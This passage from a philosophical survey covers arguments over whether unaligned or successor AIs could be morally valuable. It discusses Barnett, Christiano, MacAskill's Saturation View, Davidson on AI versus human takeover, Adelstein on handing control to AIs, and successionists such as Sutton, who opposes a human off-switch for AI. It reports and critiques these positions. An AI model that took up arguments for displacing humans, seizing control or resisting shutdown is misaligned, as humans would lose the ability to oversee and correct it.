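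Another critic argued that AIs won't care about the things humans care about, so a universe they controlled would be worse "by our lights". Barnett suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary this sounds. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says that privileging human values over AI values is largely baseless from an impartial perspective. He would be as happy to give some control of the future to unaligned AIs as to children who don't share his values.

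The critic replied that shared genes and culture make the next generation's values much more like the present one's. Barnett noted that utilitarianism didn't exist as a culture 500 or 1,000 years ago, so human values can change a lot too. This exchange is about what the speaker values and how likely successors are to share those values. Someone who wants human friendships and human art to exist has a good reason to keep humans in charge, but not the impartial reason Barnett was asking for.

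### Welfare created on purpose

Barnett's argument mostly concerns the AIs that would do the work of a future civilization. Ryan, who works on AI safety and commented on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, thinks nearly all the value would come instead from some of the civilization's computing power being deliberately used to create good lives or experiences. In Ryan's view, this would produce far more welfare than the workers happened to have. A commenter on one of Barnett's later posts similarly suggested, in a point about hedonium, that AIs should be good tools while designers optimize something else for well-being.

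Suppose, for example, that ordinary AI work yields 1 unit of welfare for each unit of computing power, and computing designed to produce welfare yields 1,000. If humans used 1% of their computing for welfare and the rest for work, they would average about 11 units of welfare per unit of computing power. If unaligned AIs used only 0.01% for welfare, they would average about 1.1. The human-led future would be about ten times as good, although both futures would contain nearly the same number of conscious workers.

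Barnett asked why humans would devote more to welfare than AIs would. He expects people who control aligned AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Ryan answered that much of the computing might still go to altruists. For example, if people who care about total welfare hold 10% of the wealth and everyone else mainly wants status, the status-seekers might bid up the price of land on Earth and the most attractive stars, leaving vast amounts of distant computing power cheap. Ryan also expects that some people will reflect on their values, with advice from much smarter AIs, and become more altruistic.

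These are guesses about human psychology, and AIs might reflect and trade as well. But Ryan still identifies a weakness in Barnett's argument. Even if unaligned AIs would be conscious, that is weak evidence that they would fill the universe with welfare, because the beings who run a civilization may account for only a tiny part of the welfare it creates.

The argument implies that controlling the future matters more than living in it. It gives a totalist a reason to keep humans in charge while someone decides how to use the resources of space, but no lasting reason to keep humans alive. Ryan told Barnett that if humans really would waste their resources, Barnett should be excited by a campaign to persuade humanity to willingly give most of those resources to a carefully designed AI successor. Under his proposal, humans would choose their replacement as decision-maker, and the successor's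 own welfare would hardly matter.

### Using a pause to build better successors

A pause might help even if AIs should eventually run everything. Another commenter listed AI traits that developers could study first, such as social instincts, an ability to form peaceful coalitions, and reliable ways to detect one another's lies. It might also matter whether the first powerful AIs emerged during a race or while developers could proceed slowly. The commenter thought developers should also make AIs inclined to be kind to humans, since killing people who want to live frustrates existing goals.

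This argument does not depend on a preference for humans. Barnett replies that extra time might not produce better AIs, because people could use it to entrench existing institutions or their own biases. He adds that enforcing a pause could require surveillance and controls more burdensome than those on nuclear weapons, and that those powers might outlast the pause. He concedes that a short pause of known length, with no other downsides, might bring some benefits.

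Barnett's doubts about enforcing a pause should concern a totalist much more than the years lost to delay, because a permanent police state could ruin the whole future. A pause's possible gains are just as lasting, so the case for one depends on who would run it and when it would end. Barnett prefers to give AIs legal rights and bring them into society peacefully, while restraining any human or AI that threatens violence. Under this proposal, developers would still need to learn whether powerful AIs would follow the rules once they could safely break them.

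### Giving up utilitarianism instead

Some critics accept much of Barnett's reasoning and conclude that utilitarianism is wrong. One wrote that it would be evil to regard human extinction as fine because it might produce more utility, and compared the idea to a Nazi view that genocide is acceptable if superior people replace the victims. This commenter didn't think Barnett meant to endorse the idea, but thought classical utilitarianism might well imply it and took that as a reason to reject the theory. Another critic said that they value human civilization above an AI civilization that killed everyone.

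These critics concede Barnett's fifth step, that the case for delay rests on something besides utilitarianism. He accepts this, and says his argument is aimed only at people who claim to reason as impartial utilitarians. But the critics don't concede that the non-utilitarian basis for delay must be speciesism. A right against being killed protects individuals, and could protect a conscious AI as well as a human. Another contributor observed that opposing speciesism doesn't oblige anyone to accept every possible successor.

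Rights also affect how to weigh the harm of a pause. Barnett compares AI takeover to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next, since everyone now alive dies in both cases. But nobody kills a person who dies of old age. A developer who launches a dangerous AI imposes a risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it, while a government that delays the launch fails to rescue people from a disease. A utilitarian may treat the resulting deaths as equally bad, but someone who believes in rights against harm could oppose the launch unless it would save many more lives than it endangers.

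Barnett uses a thought experiment to argue that most people don't care much about the species either. In one scenario, everyone lives another 100 years in a utopia and dies peacefully, then conscious aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies painfully, then a new population of humans replaces them. He expects most people to choose the utopia. They probably would, but the scenarios also differ by 98 years of life and a great deal of suffering. The choice suggests that people care more about their own lives than about the species, but it doesn't show how much they would sacrifice for human survival if they had less to lose.

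At least one forum contributor has written that they would be happy for AIs to cause human extinction, ideally painlessly, if humans decided in 2100 to cap energy use forever and never leave Earth, because digital minds could then use more energy. The contributor also said that they strongly oppose violence and that extinction in the near term would be bad. A critic answered that the same reasoning would have justified colonists in killing the native peoples of the Americas, because modern farming could support a larger population. The exchange is direct evidence of only one person's view, and doesn't show that Barnett or many others share it.

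### Christiano's earlier question

Alignment researchers had discussed the value of unaligned AI well before Barnett's posts. In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor has to be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI.

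Christiano distinguishes two properties that sympathetic people may confuse. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a later commentary on his essay, describes them as being a moral patient, which can suffer in ways that matter morally, and being morally desirable, which depends on an AI's preferences. An AI could deserve protection from cruelty and still make terrible use of the galaxy. Christiano thinks moral desirability matters far more for the long-run future, and he warns that companies will be able to build AIs optimized to seem sympathetic.

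Christiano also doubts that people should think of AIs as their children. He says they might just as well resemble corporations, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space while maximizing some strange goal derived from profit. Barnett quotes this passage and finds it too pessimistic, since even an AI with such a goal could enjoy achieving it. Christiano had addressed that possibility in the comments on his own essay. He wrote that if nobody is trying to create valuable experiences, an AI's other goals probably won't produce a morally significant amount of them. Ryan made much the same argument to Barnett six years later.

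Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. People might feel bound to treat an alien civilization as they would want it to treat them, and the same could apply to an AI with a similar history. In an example he calls completely insane, humans simulate evolution until it produces a civilization slightly less mature than their own. They test whether its members are "nice", meaning willing to hand their own world to another nice civilization rather than risk extinction. If the simulated beings pass, the humans tell them they are in a simulation and give them control. If every civilization did this, each would lose one home and gain another. The test is meant to stop selfish civilizations from gaining new worlds while keeping their own.

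In 2018 Christiano guessed that the possibility of good successors would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, and said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. By Bostrom's calculation, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 7.5 million years if the figure is 25%, and a million years if it is 90%. Christiano and Barnett agree that an AI civilization could be valuable, but Christiano's estimate barely weakens the totalist case for safety. He also gives literal total utilitarianism little weight in his moral thinking.

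Christiano concludes that people should strongly prefer aligned AI even if they could build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor. Aligned AI would give them more time to think and still let them hand over control later, while giving control to an unaligned AI might be irreversible. He treats a good successor as a backup plan in case alignment proves too difficult. Forethought has also considered whether the best future is one in which AIs make most of the important moral decisions. It discusses the risk that this would lock in bad values or help someone seize power.

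### Which safety arguments need a preference for humans

The replies to Barnett support safety work for different reasons, most of which don't require valuing the human species for its own sake.

| Argument | Needs a preference for humans? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI could kill the people now alive | No | The size of the risk and, for a pause, the lives lost by waiting |
| Launching a dangerous AI violates people's rights | No | How firm those rights are |
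| AIs might feel nothing or suffer | No | Whether human control would lead to better experiences |
| Humans would use space better | No | Whether human values favor welfare more than AI values do |
| More time could produce better successors | No | Whether people would use the time well |
| Losing humanity is an astronomical loss, however good its successors are | Yes | Whether the species has enormous value of its own |

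Barnett's criticism succeeds against people who use Bostrom's numbers and treat losing human control as losing the whole future. They also need a claim about what AIs would feel or do. That claim is easy to defend for an AI that feels nothing and turns every planet into something nobody values. It is harder to defend for a conscious AI that treats others well but refuses to take orders from humans, which Barnett's definition also counts as unaligned.

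## MacAskill's proposal to count variety as valuable

A totalist who is also a hedonist thinks that a universe of hedonium is the best possible outcome. People who resist this conclusion usually appeal to rights, bargains or doubts about the theory, but William MacAskill proposes a different ranking of outcomes. In Forethought's draft paper *The Saturation View* (April 2026), he argues that variety has value in itself and that further copies of the same kind of life or experience add less and less value. He developed the theory, also called Saturationism, with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who will co-author the finished paper.

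MacAskill had described the idea to Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February. He called it probably his best contribution from a purely intellectual perspective, but he did not say that it is better than the total view. He recommends it to people who have already decided that they can't accept the total view.

### The case against a universe of copies

MacAskill compares two worlds with equally large populations. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He finds Variety better, but almost every existing theory of population ranks Homogeneity higher. Most theories would count raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off member as an improvement, because some people gain and nobody loses. The improved world would have the same welfare levels as Homogeneity,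 and most theories treat worlds with the same welfare levels as equally good, so they must rank Homogeneity above Variety.

Digital minds make this a practical problem, because a civilization could search for the mind that produces the most welfare per unit of resources and then run only copies of it.

MacAskill's main argument for counting variety as valuable is about choices within a life. Most people offered an extremely long life would choose many different wonderful experiences over one perfect moment on repeat, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. Utilitarians tend to think that the boundaries between persons have no deep moral importance, so he asks why variety should matter within a life but not across lives. He also points out that the first casting or carving of a great artwork seems to add more to the world than its thousandth replica.

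### How the theory works

MacAskill pictures all possible kinds of experience as points on a color wheel, with similar kinds close together. Each happy experience lights up its own point and, more weakly, the points nearby. Further light at the same place brightens it less and less, and no point can exceed a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness of its happy experiences minus the total brightness of its unhappy ones:

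V = ∫ C(t) φ(I⁺(t)) dμ(t) − ∫ C(t) φ(I⁻(t)) dμ(t)

Here t is a point on the wheel, and I⁺(t) is the amount of positive welfare there, including what spills over from similar experiences. I⁻(t) is the corresponding amount of negative welfare. The function φ converts welfare into brightness, rising from 0 toward 1 and flattening as welfare increases. C(t) is the most value that a point can contribute, and μ measures the size of each region. Since the total of C is finite, the value of the best possible world is also finite.

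The theory further holds that no single kind of experience can produce the maximum possible value, however many copies exist. It also holds that experiences barely worth having can produce only a limited part of that value, so no number of them can match the best worlds. This second condition blocks the usual form of the repugnant conclusion.

In a follow-up post answering readers, also called *The Saturation View*, MacAskill explains that extra copies of a life still add value, and that a second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much as the first. A copy with a trivial change, such as a different shade on a background object, counts much like an exact copy. Filling the universe with trivially different copies of one mind would therefore not satisfy the theory.

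### One mind against a million kinds

Suppose a builder can run a trillion minds. They could all be copies of one blissful mind, each with 10 units of welfare, or they could be a million different kinds of mind, with a million copies of each and 1 unit per copy. On the total view, the first population is ten times as valuable, because it has 10 trillion units of welfare and the second has 1 trillion.

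Suppose a kind with total welfare W contributes W ÷ (W + h), where h is the welfare at which its contribution reaches half its maximum. Suppose also that the kinds are too different for welfare of one kind to count toward another. The result then depends on h.

| h, in units of welfare | One blissful mind, a trillion copies | A million kinds, a million copies each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.00 | 500,000 |
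| 1 trillion | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |

The varied population is far more valuable if h is a million. But if h is 1,000 trillion, neither population comes close to saturation, and the blissful copies are more valuable by almost the same ten-to-one ratio as under totalism.

MacAskill prefers a high value because he wants his theory to agree with totalism in normal situations. As an illustration, he suggests that a kind might need trillions of trillions of trillions of copies, or about 10³⁶, to get halfway. At that level, a trillion copies of one blissful mind would still be better than a million kinds. Variety would start to outweigh numbers only in populations on the scale of the 10³⁸ minds that Bostrom thought the Virgo Supercluster could support.

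The limit on value also gives a reason to refuse some gambles, but only after many rounds. In the double-or-nothing bet that Cowen put to Bankman-Fried, each round has a 51% chance of winning. Suppose the people on Earth have 80 billion units of welfare ahead of them, all their experiences count as one kind, and h is 10³⁶. Someone who maximized expected value would play 78 rounds before stopping, and the chance that anyone would still exist by then is less than one in 10²².

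Under MacAskill's theory, uniform hedonium is no longer the best outcome, but a varied form of it might be. He leans toward counting experiences instead of whole lives, so a galaxy of disconnected blissful moments could score very well if the moments were different enough. Friendships, memories and plans would matter only for the experiences they made possible.

### What share humans would get

Suppose each of the million digital kinds produces 1,000 units of welfare per unit of resources, and biological humans, as one further kind, produce 1. If a kind produces e units of welfare per unit of resources and already has r units of resources, giving it slightly more adds value at the rate eh ÷ (er + h)². The best division of resources makes this rate equal for every kind that receives any.

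At first humans receive nothing, because the same resources do more good elsewhere. They receive a share only once every digital kind has reached about 97% of its maximum value. If h is 10³⁶, the digital minds have about 3 × 10⁴³ units of welfare in total by then. When resources are plentiful, the best amount for each kind is proportional to 1 ÷ √e. Humans therefore get about 32 times as much as each digital kind, since they need more to reach the same brightness. Their share of all resources approaches 0.003%, or around 3 million galaxies out of a hundred billion. If human experience covered 1,000 kinds instead of one, the share would approach 3%.

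These figures are based on the assumption that only biological humans can have human experiences. MacAskill sorts experiences by features such as their emotional quality, complexity and content, not by whether the being that has them is biological. If a computer could run the same experiences with a thousandth of the resources, the best way to include human experiences would be to run them digitally. The best future would then include human-like experiences without biological humans.

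### Whether it protects people now alive

The builder in the earlier example could replace 8 billion humans with a trillion digital minds, at 10 units of welfare each. If h is 10³⁶, the Saturation View is nearly linear at this scale and favors the replacement as strongly as totalism does.

A low h can make things worse for the people now alive, because similar experiences in the past count too. Roughly 100 billion people have already lived. If each had 10 units of welfare, and h is a million, the result depends on how many kinds there are:

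| How the minds divide into kinds | Value lost if the humans die | Value the digital minds add |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are one kind, digital minds are one new kind | 0.00000007 | 1 |
| Humans are a million kinds, digital minds are one new kind | 19,000 | 1 |
| Humans are a million kinds, digital minds are a million new kinds | 19,000 | 909,000 |

If all humans count as one kind, past generations have already contributed almost all the value that humanity can, so the deaths of 8 billion people would matter very little under the theory. If humans are very diverse, the theory implies that replacing them with copies of a single mind would be much worse than keeping them, but that replacing them with an equally diverse digital population would be better, by about 47 to 1. Because the theory values variety, it protects living people only until something else can provide that variety with fewer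 resources.

In a footnote to his forum summary, *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that people generally ought to bring about the best outcome only if consequentialism is true, so he isn't offering the theory as a guide to how people may treat one another. Any firm protection for living people would therefore have to come from rights, which a totalist about outcomes can also accept.

### Objections to valuing variety

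The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and no one better off. In the trillion-mind example, choosing a million kinds reduces welfare by 9 trillion units. MacAskill accepts that variety is a feature of the whole pattern and not a benefit to each person, but replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must say something similar. He adds that when a life is varied, there is no real complaint to make on behalf of a single moment that could have been more blissful.

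*The Reified Referent*, a forum essay, sharpens Thornley's point with an example. Two people live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In the first world, one has a massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In the second, both have the meal. Every experience is equally good, so neither person has a reason to prefer either world, but the Saturation View ranks the first higher. A commenter replied that nobody experiences a sum of welfare either, so the totalist also judges from outside. The reply is fair, but when a total rises, the totalist can at least point to someone with more welfare.

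The analogy with a single life is too weak to support MacAskill's argument. A reader of *The Saturation View some responses* observed that people care about the shape of their own lives, but they needn't judge a universe in the same way. Wiblin told MacAskill that variety doesn't appeal to him very strongly, and that if he had climbed Everest and forgotten it, he would happily climb it again.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter gave a more extreme example of sacrificing welfare for variety. If nobody had ever eaten an M&M, giving one person the first could be better than giving perfect bliss to infinitely many people, provided that enough others had already enjoyed the same bliss. The formula does imply this. For a candy worth 1 unit, it happens once the bliss already enjoyed exceeds about h² units. That is only a trillion units if h is a million, but it is 10⁷² if h is 10³⁶, far more than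 Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives could plausibly contain. A high h therefore makes the worst tradeoffs practically irrelevant, but it also makes variety irrelevant until populations are enormous.

#### Dividing experiences into kinds

Everything above depends on how finely someone divides the wheel. One newsletter reader asked whether having an identical twin lowered his moral worth. Another imagined a single life that included friendship, art, sport, scholarship and romance, and asked what would be wrong with copying it forever. That life might already cover most of what matters if the divisions are coarse, whereas very fine divisions seem to make it valuable to keep adding permutations of the same things.

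MacAskill told Wiblin that he had said little about what the space of lives is like and preferred to study the theory's structure first. In the paper, he suggests that moral judgment itself may have to determine which differences count. Counting experiences instead of lives helps with the twin case, because twins have many different experiences, and a high h means that one near-duplicate makes almost no difference. But no one can independently check whether humans occupy one part in a million of the wheel or one part in ten, and their share of the future depends on the answer.

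The same freedom weakens his way of avoiding the repugnant conclusion. A forum commenter saw no reason to assume that barely good experiences are less varied than excellent ones, and called the assumption an ad hoc patch. MacAskill answers that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely good version. He also says people may reasonably adopt the assumption because they find the alternative repugnant. Even with this assumption, he accepts a version of the conclusion in which people's great joys and great suffering almost cancel out.

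#### Suffering

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his theory concerns suffering. If the badness of suffering saturates as the value of happiness does, more of a kind that is already widespread makes the world only very slightly worse. With h at a million, the first million units of some kind of suffering subtract 0.5 from the value of the world. After a trillion units, another million subtract about 500 billion times less, though the victims suffer just as much as the earlier ones did. This is especially troubling for digital minds, since a cruel owner could make a trillion copies of the same suffering mind.

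MacAskill could count suffering without limit, as totalists do, but happiness would still have a limit. Enough suffering would then outweigh any possible good, and a tiny chance of vast enough suffering would dominate every decision. He argues that any theory that limits how bad things can get and ranks gambles by expected value will sometimes give extra suffering very little weight. He would set the limit astronomically high, which makes such cases rare but doesn't eliminate them. He answers the separate objection that varied tortures are no worse than uniform ones by saying that the theory could treat all suffering as one kind.

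#### Lives elsewhere

Wiblin also disliked the idea that a project to fill the solar system with something wonderful could lose much of its value because distant aliens had already done the same. MacAskill replied that most experiences cover such a small part of the range of possible experiences that populations will rarely overlap, and that every theory except totalism and its close relatives has some problem of this kind. In an infinite universe, though, every kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times, so no one could add any value. He leaned toward saying that further happy experiences would still add infinitesimal value and so would still be improvements.

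### A good future as well as survival

The Saturation View supports a claim MacAskill was already making. *Better Futures*, Forethought's 2025 essay series, argues that making the future good may matter as much as making sure there is one. Suppose civilization has a 75% chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve 20% of its potential value. The expected value is then 15% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 20%, while doubling the quality of the surviving future would raise it to 30%.

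MacAskill writes that if variety matters, a future full of joyful and diverse human-inspired lives but no alien or AI-like ones might capture only a small fraction of the possible value. His theory therefore gives people a reason to create nonhuman minds even if human-like ones would be just as happy. He also suggests that groups who would each choose the same best life might agree to live differently, so that together they include more of the possible kinds of life.

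MacAskill prefers to aim for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society is likely to find its way to a very good future, with power widely distributed and people free to trade. He does not conclude from his arguments that we should program a moral theory into an AI and let it take charge, and he told Wiblin that making AI a classical utilitarian and handing over to it seems very bad. Two of Forethought's other publications consider what would happen if AIs did take charge, and critics of the movement have used both against it.

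#### Davidson on human and AI takeover

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a world seized by an AI with one seized by a person or small group using AI. Davidson describes the piece as a rough research note and calls AI takeover a serious risk, but leans toward thinking AI takeover would be the less bad of the two. Developers train AIs to be kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans. People who seize power are also more likely than most to be vengeful or sadistic.

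He then raises doubts, because an AI that seizes power is atypical and the takeover itself suggests that its training failed. Suppose that human values average 0 on a moral scale with a standard deviation of 1, that AI values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and that only humans and AIs below −2 seize power. The AIs that take over would then average about −3.6 and the humans about −2.4, even though AIs in general have the higher average. Davidson partly discounts this effect, because seizing power may reveal more about a willingness to break rules than about ultimate goals. But he also worries that future AIs will learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity instead of kindness, and might use the future for something nearly worthless.

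A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, noted that readers were treating "might be worse" as "will be worse in expectation". The commenter recalled that several people there had earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better. Davidson is comparing two disasters, and preferring one doesn't mean wanting it to happen.

#### Adelstein on handing over control

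Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, recommends giving AIs control under certain conditions in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a personal guest post he wrote while visiting Forethought. He argues that AIs could become wiser and more virtuous than people, and that humans would probably ignore moral truths they found strange. He guesses that a future run on a sensible compromise between moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future nobody steers would have less than a tenth of that.

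Adelstein thinks that before handing over most decisions to AIs, people should have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, are excellent at philosophy, and have preferences that are stable but still open to good arguments. The AIs should also be far more intelligent than humans and have proved themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company. He addresses whether to hand over control, but not when. In a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, he said that some handovers might be really bad.

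He thinks the change might come from giving digital minds political rights, since they could eventually outnumber human voters. In a footnote he says that he favors a "worthy successor" over an "eternal hominid kingdom", terms he borrows from the writer Dan Faggella. This comes close to successionism, but he describes AIs succeeding humans as decision-makers. Humans could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the cosmos.

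Adelstein wants the AIs to follow whatever moral truths they discover, so this arrangement would be as fragile as the Milky Way reserve if they settled on strict totalism. He suggests that an early handover should include a legal process for humans to take back control, but this would help only while the AIs still obeyed the law.

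## Panickssery and Hendrycks against the replacement of humans

Adelstein would let AIs that are wiser than people decide what happens to most of the cosmos. Nina Panickssery and Dan Hendrycks, who work on AI safety, think too many people around them accept this kind of reasoning. Both defend **partiality**, the view that people may care more about those close to them than about everyone else. Panickssery treats it as an ordinary human preference, while Hendrycks has tried to turn it into a formal theory.

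### Attachment to one's own kind

Panickssery explained in an essay on LessWrong why she is not a successionist. She thinks utilitarianism implies that people should be content for an AI to replace them if it really maximizes value. She says sensible utilitarians add caveats about how hard it is to define value and to check what an AI is pursuing. But these are practical, and a good enough AI would satisfy them.

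Panickssery believes the risk of extinction from AI is low. If she thought it were higher, she would be very concerned by the support she sees in the AI safety community, where she believes a large fraction endorses replacing humans with a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI. She has the impression that many would even prefer this to a future in which human descendants slowly settled other planets. She gives no figure, and none of the surveys of effective altruists or alignment researchers put that question to a large sample. The view she describes also applies only to sufficiently aligned AI, and the AIs that safety researchers worry about most are not well aligned.

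Panickssery objects to replacing humans out of loyalty to humanity, which she compares to her loyalty to her family. She would never kill or sterilize her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. In the comments she added that she prefers her own family to a stranger's but doesn't think the stranger should share that preference. Her critics usually ask why a definition of value should require biological humans. She agrees that such a definition would be hard to justify, but her objection doesn't need one. She would oppose a digital future even if totalists were right that it would contain more welfare.

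Panickssery doesn't want humanity to stay the same forever. She would accept gradual change, like the evolution of apes into humans, if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She might accept a sped-up version of human evolution on a computer, provided that faithful copies of her family started it and every later generation really lived.

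One reader argued that an aligned AI would start from a world that already has humans in it and would replace them only if that were right, which seemed unlikely. Panickssery answered that she had no reason to expect what is right to match her own wish for descendants. Another commenter thought that most of humanity might, after reflection, endorse some form of successionism and even regard having an unenhanced child as abuse. An AI that faithfully served humanity's considered values could then override hers, so alignment alone might not protect biological humans.

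A commenter also objected to her appeal to biology, arguing that people shouldn't act on a preference just because it is innate. The commenter reported having a hardwired urge to hurt opponents and working hard to suppress it. Someone replied that this urge sabotages a person's other goals, whereas love of one's own kind need not. The first commenter answered that such love could do so too, because a world with no room for sentient AIs would lose the joy and variety they might add.

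Biology alone can't justify Panickssery's preference, but most people still endorse loving their families after thinking about it. It is harder to say how much this preference permits. A parent may save their own child before two strangers, but may not kill a stranger's child to get an organ for their own. By the same reasoning, humans could decline to create successors or to hand over the planet, but they would have much less reason to destroy digital minds that already existed.

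The blogger Scott Alexander appeals to rights instead of attachment in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious, existed as distinct individuals and cared about things like art and philosophy. He then imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are presumably conscious and have hopes, yet he thinks humans should fight them. He asks whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He concludes that the rights to life, liberty and property come first, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace humans by force. On this argument, people have these rights whether or not anyone values the human species, and humans would have to respect the same rights in peaceful digital minds.

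### The charge of an insider threat

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a more serious accusation in a September 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. He argues that a large fraction of the people developing AI are utilitarians or lean heavily that way, and that the American public should see their influence as a severe insider threat. The site labels the essay guest commentary, and an EA Forum post recommending it, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, credits it to Hendrycks.

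His quotations show that some utilitarian writers rank digital futures very highly. Shulman and Bostrom, for example, write that total well-being would be much greater in a world populated by super-beneficiaries. He also cites Davidson and Adelstein on AI control. But none of these passages recommends killing anyone. The essay also quotes no utilitarian employee of an AI company on human extinction, which is a large gap because its charge is about those employees.

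Hendrycks also says that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to Earth-originating intelligent life, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans specifically. He thinks this was meant to play down the harm of human extinction. His essay cites no document or speaker. Researchers may well have used the distinction, because it follows from Bostrom's definition of existential risk. The motive he alleges is harder to accept without evidence, since a separate term for human extinction could just as easily keep people from overlooking it.

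The AI Frontiers essay relies mostly on inference to show that utilitarians have influence inside the companies. It cites staff with roots in EA and personal ties among leading figures. It also says that effective altruists preferentially hired fellow utilitarians and came to lead alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it provides no hiring data. Ties to EA are a poor guide to someone's moral theory. In the EA Survey, only about a quarter of respondents agreed that most of the future's expected value comes from digital minds.

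The essay's only numbers come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. According to AI Frontiers, Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction on moral grounds, because they expect AIs to be better than people and to improve the universe by replacing them. He estimates that about 5% think AI will be fitter for survival and that humans should embrace extinction as the fate of almost all species. If the groups don't overlap, about 15% of AI professionals accept extinction for one reason or the other.

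The essay doesn't explain how Critch arrived at either figure. Hendrycks uses the 10% to argue that utilitarian thinking is more common among AI leaders than accelerationist thinking, but the estimate covers AI professionals in general. Moral superiority also isn't a specifically utilitarian idea, since someone could admire AIs for being honest or wise without adding up anyone's welfare. The estimates suggest that a researcher who talks to many people in AI has met a fair number who accept human extinction, but they don't show how many of those people are totalists.

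Some people may hide such views. While working at xAI, Michael Druggan posted on X in favor of accelerationism, and soon afterwards announced that the job had ended because of posts about AI philosophy. Cases like this give other employees a reason to keep quiet, so public statements may understate how common these opinions are. But such cases also suggest that companies don't always tolerate these opinions.

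Hendrycks proposes that once AI can do more of its own development, the US government should block the influence of utilitarian insiders. Screening people by moral theory would be hard, because anyone planning sabotage could deny being a utilitarian. Rules that stop any employee from single-handedly releasing a model or changing its values would guard against the same danger, whatever the employee believed.

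### Successionists who don't add up welfare

Some of the most explicit public support for replacing humans comes from people who don't argue from total welfare. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), said in July 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that people should not resist succession, according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. When the reporter asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said there was nothing "sacred about human DNA".

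Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), argues from thermodynamics that matter tends to organize itself to capture more energy. He concludes that the universe favors increasingly capable systems and that people should help this process along. But a physical tendency toward an outcome doesn't show that the outcome is good. Verdon's argument also needs a premise about value, and the premise he supplies isn't total welfare.

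The difference affects what each side would build. A civilization of brilliant machines that felt nothing could satisfy someone who values intelligence or complexity for its own sake, but a totalist would consider it worthless. A hedonistic totalist would be pleased with a galaxy of hedonium that had no thoughts, which would disappoint someone who values intelligence. In practice the two sides overlap, because many people expect advanced AIs to be conscious. One of Panickssery's commenters, who had followed Verdon's arguments, said that Verdon expects sentient AI and would be unhappy with a future without sentience.

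Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, also appeals to evolution. In a book cited by Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in "cosmic evolution". Page also called Musk a "speciesist" for favoring humans. Utilitarians use that word too, but someone can reject a preference for humans and still value things other than welfare.

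The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella has organized gatherings for people interested in a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. The Center for Genetics and Society reposted part of a report on one of them, held in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. A better-documented gathering took place in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. A reporter attended after agreeing to name only the keynote speakers, and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

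People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with staff from think tanks that influence US policy. Faggella asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame that humanity carries for now and that AI might carry much further. Vox reports that the audience applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist suggested letting AI work out how to merge with humans and then letting it control its own evolution. An unnamed researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

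The remark is direct evidence that at least one employee of a major AI company accepts human extinction. But the researcher cited cultural inheritance, not total welfare, as the reason. Attendance is weak evidence of what the others believe. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, spoke there in favor of keeping AI as a tool, and some guests wanted to enhance humans rather than replace them. Vox calls the view influential and no longer fringe. According to Futurism, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier also considers it influential but thinks few people hold it.

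The AI safety researcher David Krueger also raised the matter with a Canadian parliamentary committee. He said companies keep racing because they expect someone else to build the technology if they don't, and because they want to make a great deal of money. He added that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution (transcript at openparliament.ca). Ordinary competition would drive the race even if nobody wanted AI to replace humanity.

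### Kulveit on why successionism spreads

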